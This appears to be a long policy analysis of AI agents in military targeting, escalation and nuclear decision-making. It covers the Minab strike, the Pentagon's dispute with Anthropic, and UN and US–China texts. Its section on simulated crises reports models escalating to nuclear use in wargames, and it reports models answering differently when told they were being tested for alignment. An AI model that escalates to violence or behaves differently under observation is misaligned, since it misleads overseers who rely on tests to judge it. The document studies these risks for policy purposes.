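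*Questions for Congress*, published in November (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Three answers would do most to settle AI's role at Minab: whether a list compiled by hand from the same records would have included the school, whether Maven showed its users the warnings about old data, and how long anyone spent on this target. The software's speed mattered if people working by hand would also have listed the school but removed it after an hour's study. If they would still have fired, the fault lies mainly with the records and the people who ignored the warnings.

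Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, favours the institutional explanation. She compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan that the United States called "tragic". One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Accountability was weak long before Maven. The New York Times described earlier cases from Pentagon files, including one in which American forces mistook a child for a "heavy object", and none of the cases it listed led to a finding of wrongdoing. In 2016 Crootof proposed a system of "war torts", under which states would pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons without proof of individual fault. With a similar rule for decision-support software, families would not have to argue over whether a database, a program or an officer was to blame.

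Supporters of military AI argue instead that better software could have saved the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts believe an automatic comparison with a public map might have flagged it for a person to check. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This use of AI is reasonable if someone acts on the flags, but at Minab people allegedly bypassed the reported warnings.

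On the public evidence, the case against the United States as a state is the strongest of the four, because an outdated record does not remove the duty to verify a target. A criminal case against an individual is much harder. The false label supports a defence of honest mistake, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. That defence would be much weaker if the officers who approved the strike had seen the warnings. Nothing published so far shows a defect in Maven itself, which may have processed a false record as its makers intended.

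### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to prevent harm by restricting how customers use its product. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

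The two prohibitions clashed with Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept such a term. It refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude's use in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department signed a contract with OpenAI instead (Just Security, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026).

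Each side had a serious argument. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that the Pentagon said it was not trying to eliminate human oversight of attacks but would not let a company impose conditions on it. An army can hardly plan around a tool whose maker may object halfway through a campaign, and voters cannot remove a company's board as they can a government. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, reads the later ruling as confirming that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. In Anthropic's favor, a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and companies ordinarily choose the terms on which they sell. The Pentagon could also have bought from another company without labeling Anthropic a risk.

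Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts reached opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk.

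The rulings addressed different powers, so the second did not simply overturn the first. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) nevertheless called the second ruling a victory for the Pentagon, and in practical terms it was. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal. No later ruling was public by early December.

The dispute over who sets the limits has so far favoured the government. Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms but could not impose its own, and a competitor was available. The appeals court decided whether the department could exclude Claude, but did not rule on the merits of a ban on autonomous killing.

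A win for Anthropic might not have changed much for agents that prepare decisions. Rickli and Knappe cite reports that Claude was built into Maven during the Iran campaign, when Anthropic's two prohibitions still stood. Recommending targets for a person to approve is not "lethal autonomous warfare" in any ordinary sense, so the prohibitions probably allowed it. A supplier worried about that use would need a narrower term, such as one barring its model from ranking targets unless someone has checked the age of the underlying intelligence. The Pentagon's preferred wording, which permits any lawful use, also leaves the department to decide what is lawful and will make it harder to share the blame with the supplier when it decides wrongly.

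## How agents could start or widen a conflict between states

If the crane hit by mistake in the launcher example had been just across a border, the neighbouring government would have known that a missile had killed five people on its territory. It would have had no way of knowing that an agent had confused two trucks, and it might have had only hours to decide whether an attack had begun. Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, can follow even if neither side wants it.

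### How one error becomes a crisis

Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides an "AI-powered military crisis" between states into four phases. Sisson works at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and her paper comes out of its unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Applied to the crane, the phases are:

1. **Initiation.** A system fails, or a government uses it in a provocative or dangerous way, knowingly or not. Here the agent mistakes the crane for the launcher.
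2. **Action.** Other states see only what the system does. A missile crosses the border.
3. **Effect.** Five workers die on the neighbour's soil.
4. **Response.** The neighbour can limit itself to dealing with the damage, attack the force that fired, or retaliate elsewhere.

If a state also relies on AI in its response, that system could fail or provoke the other side, so the response to one crisis can start another. Sisson distinguishes errors that engineers can identify from those they can't. Errors they can't identify would be especially awkward in a crisis, because the government at fault could not explain to the other state what had happened.

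The model sorts causes but doesn't estimate how likely they are, and Sisson writes that there is no widely accepted way to do so. The model also doesn't explain why a government would respond more forcefully than the original harm warranted. Agents could contribute to such a response in several ways.

### Routes to escalation

If one army's agents can produce strike options within seconds, its rival must prepare for an attack with almost no warning. The rival moves its launchers out of garrison sooner, lets junior commanders fire without asking for approval, and buys faster agents. The first army's agents detect the movement and report it as preparation for war. Both governments now think they have less time to decide, although each has only tried to avoid being caught unprepared. Global Challenges Foundation (2025) describes the start of this chain, in which faster processing pushes adversaries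 to develop similar systems and leaves less time for human judgment. The later steps are not inevitable. A government whose forces could survive a first strike can wait, so the pressure is worst for a state that fears losing its weapons before it can launch them.

A malfunction can also look like an attack. Suppose an agent defending a network traces an intrusion to a foreign server and shuts it down, without detecting that the server also carries radar data for the other side's air defences. During a crisis, officers there could take the loss of radar for the start of an attack. The first government could explain that it was an accident, but a government that had attacked deliberately might say the same. Such accidents do not always lead to conflict. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, which protested but did not retaliate. That was a single unarmed missile,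 fired in peacetime, and it killed nobody. A faulty agent could be harder to excuse, because the same software might fail at the same moment in every headquarters using it, which would make the errors look planned.

Two agents can escalate against each other even if both work as intended. For example, each side of a disputed strait might have patrol drones directed by an agent. One agent sends a drone closer to identify a vessel. The other classifies the approach as hostile and switches on a targeting radar. The first treats the radar as a sign of imminent fire and jams it, and the second, having lost its radar, fires. Both agents had permission for every step, and the exchange is over before either watch officer has worked out what started it. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, AI-enabled decisions and strikes would make confrontations between China and the United States more intense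 and loss of control more likely.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested a very simple version of this problem. Agents built on language models chose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. Early war was common. When the agents could send public messages, fewer wars began with both sides attacking at once, and a disproportionate share of the wars that still occurred were attacks by one side only.

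Software can easily miss restraint, because governments often show it by not acting or by how they carry out an attack. In June 2025, Iran gave notice before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar. President Trump thanked Iran for the warning and announced a ceasefire the same day. An agent that only counted launches would have recorded a missile attack on a US base and might have advised preparing for more. An agent that could read the warning might do better, since language models are good at interpreting messages. The danger is greatest when the signal travels through a channel the agent can't monitor, such as a call between two foreign ministers, while the agent keeps updating strike options from its sensors.

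Agents could also make it politically easier for leaders to use force. A leader who sends drones instead of pilots and infantry risks fewer of the deaths that turn voters and legislators against a war. People on the other side still die, and their government may retaliate against troops or cities that the leader had not planned to put at risk. The Global Challenges Foundation lists a lower threshold for starting a conflict as a serious risk. The 2011 air campaign in Libya offers some precedent, since the Obama administration argued that it did not need continued approval from Congress, partly because it exposed few Americans to danger.

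But unmanned systems can also make it easier for states to hold back. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Putting fewer soldiers at risk could therefore make states more likely to use force first but less likely to retaliate when they lose only machines.

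### The 2010 flash crash

Stock markets provide a well-documented case of machines reacting to each other faster than people could follow. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, US market regulators found that a large fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace that depended on trading volume but not on price. High-frequency trading firms bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to each other. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Then the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

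The fund's program followed its users' instructions. It treated high volume as a sign of many buyers, when much of the volume came from the same firms trading contracts with each other. Agents in a crisis could make a similar mistake if each took the other's reaction as new evidence of hostility.

Some differences between the crash and war make war look worse. The exchange that the traders used could stop them all at once, but rival armies have no shared system that could do this. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades that day, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone. Other differences are reassuring. Trading programs could buy and sell without approval, but the Pentagon says a person decides on every strike that Agent Network proposes. Ships and troops also take hours or days to move, which gives people time to intervene. The crash is therefore most relevant to cyber operations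 and to drones at close quarters, where agents might be authorised to act and able to reach an opponent immediately.

### What models do in simulated crises

No public record shows how agents behave in a real crisis between nuclear powers, so researchers have tested language models in simulated ones. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for imaginary nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed some initial escalation and that most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Those models are out of date, but a 2025 study of 12 newer ones found similar results.

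The most detailed study since then is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which could differ. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

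Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be only a signal, its opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games, but in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

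All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident. The game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and it told only the side that had made the move about the change. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another, and the game turned both into all-out attacks. These cases illustrate how a malfunction can look like an attack, but they aren't evidence of how often that would happen, because Payne set the accident rate and accidents could only make an action more extreme.

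Other rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and the gain grew with the difference between the two sides' actions. A side that gained enough territory won the game. A model that made a concession would usually have lost territory. In one scenario, models read a warning that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation", and in another they read that "all options must be considered". The three all-out wars all occurred in those two scenarios.

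The 95% figure may also be too high. It includes every game that reached the level of a tactical strike or above, and two of the options above that level, a threat against cities and a final warning, don't involve using a weapon.

Panda and Reddie (2026) raise a broader objection in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that wargames exist to reveal human judgment under pressure, so a game between models shows only how models behave. They think the escalation is unsurprising because the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the text that models learn from. This explanation is plausible, but the escalation would still matter if an army used such a model for advice.

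### How much depends on the test

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and Scale AI, is the closest thing to a follow-up of Payne's study, though its design was very different. It tested eight models on multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

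Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a nuclear strike presented as the last move of a board game, because several models refuse when asked about one directly. The model advised a country whose opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed a win. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every version.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests while keeping the model the same.

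| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis lasting many turns | Reached the level of tactical use in 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move against an opponent unable to retaliate | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

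These figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a long game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Even allowing for that difference, nobody could predict from them how a deployed agent built on GPT-5.2 would behave.

Smaller changes to a prompt can also affect whether a model escalates. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese but left the rest of the prompt in English, its launch rate fell from 93% to 37%. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the two countries' actual policies. But when the researchers repeated the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices for 24% of the escalation prompts.

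Models also give different answers when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's score went down. An army that tells its agents when it is testing their safety could therefore get results that are too reassuring.

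Few studies compare models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) found that older models agreed with human experts on about half of 21 possible actions in a crisis between the United States and China. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether they first simulated a discussion among the players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four exercises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, but only 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Both the models and the students took more severe actions as the exercises went on. This suggests that not all escalation should be blamed on software, although students are a poor stand-in for a national security staff.

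Real leaders also have advisers, lawyers and allies who can object, and most of the simulations leave them out. An agent's advice would have to get past these people before it caused a war. The simulations can't measure how much they would catch, which depends on the supervision problems already described, including how much time they had and whether they could see what the agent had left out. The simulations are better at showing that a model's restraint in one setting may disappear in another, so an army would need to test the complete agent, with its own instructions, data and tools, as Jensen and colleagues recommend for any model in production.

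### Agents in nuclear warning and planning

Governments have been clearest about human control in the case of nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should make the decision to use them. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the founding director of Project Maven (CNAS, *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare*, 2026), writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that launch decisions should remain "the sole domain of human leaders". But the process leading to a launch decision includes detecting a possible attack, assessing it and preparing options, and an agent could work on all of those without authority to fire anything. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) raises the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient.

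An agent used for early warning might combine satellite and radar data to estimate whether missiles are on their way. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, so leaders would have to decide quickly and might have little other information. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. An agent could have helped Petrov by pointing out the missing radar evidence, but it could also have merged everything into a single confident estimate, hiding the conflict between satellite and radar data that gave him reason to doubt the alarm.

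An agent used in planning could draft the options a president sees and leave others out. Carnegie Endowment (2024) used a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan to explore how an AI adviser might affect National Security Council discussions, and suggested that the effects could be greater if the United States knew its adversaries had one too. If such an adviser proposed nuclear threats as readily as the models in the CSIS study did, leaders could come to see those threats as a routine choice.

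Agents with no nuclear role could also affect nuclear stability. The launcher agent hunts for mobile missile launchers, some of which carry nuclear weapons. A country relies on such launchers, and on submarines, to retaliate after a first strike. If its rival's agents get good at finding the launchers, the country may fear losing them and, in a crisis, fire early or disperse them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* lists the erosion of this "assured second-strike capability" among the hazards of AI in nuclear systems. Promising to hunt only conventional launchers might not help much. In a reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue, points out that many missiles and bombers can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and that telling nuclear systems from conventional ones is often technically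 infeasible.

A government might see an advantage in giving up some control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier experiments, which Payne cites, suggest that a threat may be more believable if a machine will carry it out and no leader can back down. But this would also make it harder to stop a retaliation that began with a false alarm.

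### How agents could steady a crisis

Supporters of AI in nuclear systems argue that bad information is dangerous too. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that better detection could strengthen deterrence if governments manage the hazards. A conversation with two former US officials in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* considers whether better data and advice might speed up escalation without making nuclear war less likely.

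The speed of agents could also help prevent conflict. If an agent needs one minute to check an alarm that used to take staff ten, leaders have nine more minutes to think or to telephone the other side. An agent could also search for innocent explanations when a radar goes silent, or remind tired staff that the other side's bombers have not moved. A government that is confident it would see a real attack coming has less reason to act on a doubtful one. The simulations also offer some support for this. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one of Payne's scenarios, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

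These benefits depend on leaders using the extra minutes to deliberate. If they use the time to strike sooner, or their rival expects them to, both sides are under pressure again. Similarly, better surveillance can reassure the country that has it but alarm the one whose launchers it can find.

The case for agents is also stronger for some tasks than for others. Whether a missile is in the air is a question of fact, and engineers can test an agent against old alarms and recorded launches. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* recommends that the Pentagon use language models for a much harder task, understanding how a conflict might escalate and how an adversary would respond. There is no record of a nuclear war between states to test such forecasts against, and current models often give different answers to the same question. In the CSIS study,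 which put each question to the models five times, they gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the questions about escalation.

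## What states have agreed and whether it covers agents

No treaty deals specifically with military AI, let alone with agents. An army that uses agents still has to obey international humanitarian law and the UN Charter's limits on the use of force. Governments have also adopted a report on autonomous weapons, several sets of voluntary principles and a series of UN resolutions, and American and Chinese leaders have reached a few understandings. None of these creates a new legal duty, but their wording matters because negotiators tend to start from language that governments have already accepted.

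### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia. They decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The latest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

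The CCW expert group has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so states agreed to draft possible rules before deciding whether the rules would be binding. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish institute SIPRI, describes long arguments about scope. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it because whether a weapon kills depends on how someone uses it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only systems that could identify, select and engage targets. Most others feared that including "identify" would make the group's work too narrow.

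After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the key paragraph, number 25, which kept the words "lethal" and "identify". Under it, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines at least one weapon with technological components, all "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it.

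The rest of the report covers existing law, prohibitions, human control, testing and accountability, according to the chair's summary in an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have prohibited using a system if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also advised states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and to keep the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters.

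Some of this changed before states reached consensus. Austria complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The ICRC had already objected that the July draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to restore a rule limiting the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. It argued that a tank remains a military objective, whereas a bus that briefly carried soldiers may be civilian again by the time a weapon strikes it.

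The phrase about human control also seems to have changed. The December draft had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the transcripts, Turkey refers to "control and human judgment", where "human" no longer modifies "control". A government that wanted to count software limits as control could cite that wording.

The report has no legal force, since the group only recommended that a later conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to future discussions. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Turkey stated before the report's adoption that the elements create no new obligations and that human judgment and control are not new legal standards. Human Rights Watch nonetheless judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

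That decision fell to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed 30 days of negotiations across 2027 and 2028 to produce a draft protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted one within a year. The attempt to agree on a mandate for a binding treaty failed early on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, quotes the weaker mandate that replaced it. Under this mandate, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. They have two years to do so, according to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

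Accounts of the outcome differ in emphasis. Bot Mutiny reports a collapse caused by Russian objections, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also cites American opposition, and Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) describes a small agreement. "Collapse" fairly describes the failure to agree on a treaty mandate. But states did make progress by agreeing to develop an instrument, because the expert group's previous task was only to formulate elements. Any government can still block the text or insist that it stay voluntary.

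### Votes in the UN General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on these subjects are only recommendations. It adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each sponsored by Austria with a varied group of other states. The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, in which 96 states took part. Bruun and colleagues report that many of them welcomed the chance to discuss matters the Geneva talks mostly leave aside, such as police use of autonomous weapons.

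On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a further resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on these weapons. Løvold reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel) and 9 abstentions. Three weeks later in Geneva, the consensus rule allowed two of those five states to block a decision, which they could not do in New York.

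Other resolutions go beyond weapons. In December 2024 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use. It also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, which led to the first UN report on the subject in 2025. It then agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. This work covers planning agents, but Bruun and colleagues observe that much of the discussion is still about terms and concerns rather than concrete measures. In December 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it.

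### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States proposed its own principles, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. Published counts of the endorsing states vary, mainly because governments kept joining. About thirty had endorsed it when the United States announced the first group. By late November 2024, the State Department listed 58, including the United States but not China or Russia.

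The declaration applies to military AI in general, including software that supports decisions. Endorsing states should give each system an explicit, well-defined use, test it within that use, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications. Personnel should have enough training to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and provides no way to check whether a government follows it.

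The REAIM summits cover similar ground with a larger and less stable group of states:

- In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including both the United States and China, endorsed a short "Call to Action" on responsible military AI.
- In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action", under which people remain accountable for AI's effects and keep appropriate involvement in its use. The United States endorsed it and China did not.
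- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed "Pathways to Action". Its principles include clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. The United States and China both declined. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed.

All three documents are voluntary. The summit texts have become more detailed as the two countries with the most advanced AI have stopped endorsing them, so the only text both countries accepted is the least demanding.

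### What American and Chinese leaders have said

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's account contained the same points. They signed no agreement, and Biden left office two months later. Because the two accounts match, this is still the clearest statement the two governments have made together about military AI.

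In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The channel could help after an accident, when one government needs to explain what its software did, but it doesn't limit what either side may deploy. Whether it would cover the crane strike across a border depends on what the two governments count as an AI incident.

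The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the public accounts of that meeting differ. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither statement is specifically about military decisions.

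The claim about military decisions comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. He said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in them, and counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. ("SI" stands for superintelligence.)

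Until both governments publish the same words, as they did in 2024, Bessent's account is one official's report of what two other people said. It may well be correct, since China's phrase is compatible with it and leaders often agree on things that their officials write down later. But China could deny having agreed to anything on military decisions without contradicting its own statement.

### Testing the texts against four agents

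Four cases show how much these texts cover. The first is an agent on board a drone that selects and attacks a vehicle. The second is the launcher agent, a planning agent that searches, discards and drafts while a commander approves each strike. The third is a cyber agent that traces an intrusion and disables a foreign server while its operators are asleep. The fourth is an agent that drafts options for a president who has just received warning of a nuclear attack.

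In the table, "specific" means the wording directly addresses this kind of use. "General" means only broad principles apply, which an army could probably satisfy without changing much. "Outside" means the wording doesn't cover this kind of use.

| Text | Agent in a weapon | Planning agent | Cyber agent | Nuclear adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group report (2026) | Specific | Disputed, probably outside | Mostly outside | Outside |
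| CCW mandate of 21 November 2026 | Specific, but no rules yet | Depends on the final scope | Depends on the final scope | Probably outside |
| Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons (2023–2026) | Specific | Outside | Mostly outside | Outside |
| Assembly resolution on military AI (2024) | General | General | General | General |
| Assembly resolution on nuclear command (2025) | Outside | Outside | Outside | Specific |
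| Political Declaration (2023) | General | General | General | General |
| REAIM documents (2023–2026) | General | General | General | Specific in the Seoul text |
| Biden–Xi statements (2024) | General | General | General | Final decision only |
| US–China dialogue and channel (September 2026) | No limits | No limits | No limits | No limits |
| Trump–Xi talks (November 2026) | No agreed text | No agreed text | No agreed text | No agreed text |

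No text in the table is specific about the planning agent or the cyber agent, although planning is the use closest to the field and cyber agents may have the most freedom to act. None of the texts is legally binding, so "specific" refers to how closely the wording fits a use, not how strongly states have committed to it.

### The agent inside a weapon

The Geneva talks concern agents that select and attack targets, and paragraph 25 applies whether a language model or older software does the selecting. Before the report's adoption, the chair recorded that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so whether a system counts depends on what it can do, not on what engineers designed it to do.

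The expert group therefore chose to classify systems by what they can do rather than by what they are authorized to do. A drone that can complete a mission alone seems to fall under paragraph 25 even if its owner requires an operator to approve every attack. This closes an obvious loophole, since a commander could drop the approval requirement overnight. It may also annoy governments that keep a person in charge of such drones and don't consider them autonomous weapons.

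The chair's statement also helps classify the swarm sent after a formation of tanks. He distinguished a "specific group of targets" that personnel have determined themselves from a class of targets within which the system makes its own choices. If the brigade identifies one formation and the drones attack only that, a human has chosen the group, but if the order is to destroy any tanks in the valley, the system is choosing and the description applies. An agent that interpreted the brigade's order for one formation as covering a tank in a village would also be making its own choice. The chair's reading settles how to classify that system, but somebody would still have to find out what the agent had done.

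### The planning agent

Paragraph 25 describes systems that need no human intervention before an attack. A commander who approves each strike does intervene, so on an ordinary reading the paragraph does not cover the launcher agent, however much the agent decided beforehand. The report's requirement of human judgment would then apply only to the weapon, as the American directive's does.

EJIL: Talk! gives a reason to doubt this reading. Earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, while the final text has components "operating together", which could be much looser. The old wording excluded a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of a weapon system because it could contribute to an attack, and a state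 might then have to give it a legal review. The chair told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

Even the broader reading would only help if the whole network could attack without a human. If the launcher agent's options go to a missile battery that software could also fire directly, the agent, sensors and battery together might be capable of an unassisted attack, and the commander's approval would be a setting that could be switched off. The network has no such capability if the options go to a crew who have to load and fire by hand. The broader reading could therefore cover one headquarters but not another running identical planning software, which is awkward if the concern is what the agent leaves out.

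The broader documents do cover the launcher agent, but they require little. Under the Political Declaration, an army would define the agent's use, test it, train the staff and put a senior official in charge, all of which a careful army would do anyway. The declaration doesn't require anyone to show the commander which trucks the agent ruled out, or to leave enough time to look at them. The warning about automation bias comes closest, but it concerns training, and warnings have had only mixed success in experiments.

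### The cyber agent

Paragraph 25 covers a cyber agent only if the combination includes a weapon and can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Malicious code that shuts down a hospital's power supply might meet both conditions, if states agreed that code can be a weapon. An agent that disables a server used by hackers almost certainly wouldn't. Keeping the word "lethal" matters more for cyber agents than for drones, most of which can kill someone even when their targets are objects.

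Another set of UN texts deals with cyberspace directly. In 2015 the General Assembly called on states to be guided by voluntary norms, one of which is that states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of their obligations. This norm applies whether a person or an agent carries out the state's action, but it covers only intentional damage. If an agent shuts down a foreign server without detecting that a power company also relies on it, the damage is an accident, and the norm does not address how closely anyone should have supervised the agent. The general documents on military AI call for human responsibility and the ability to switch systems off, but these are not much help when the action takes a few seconds.

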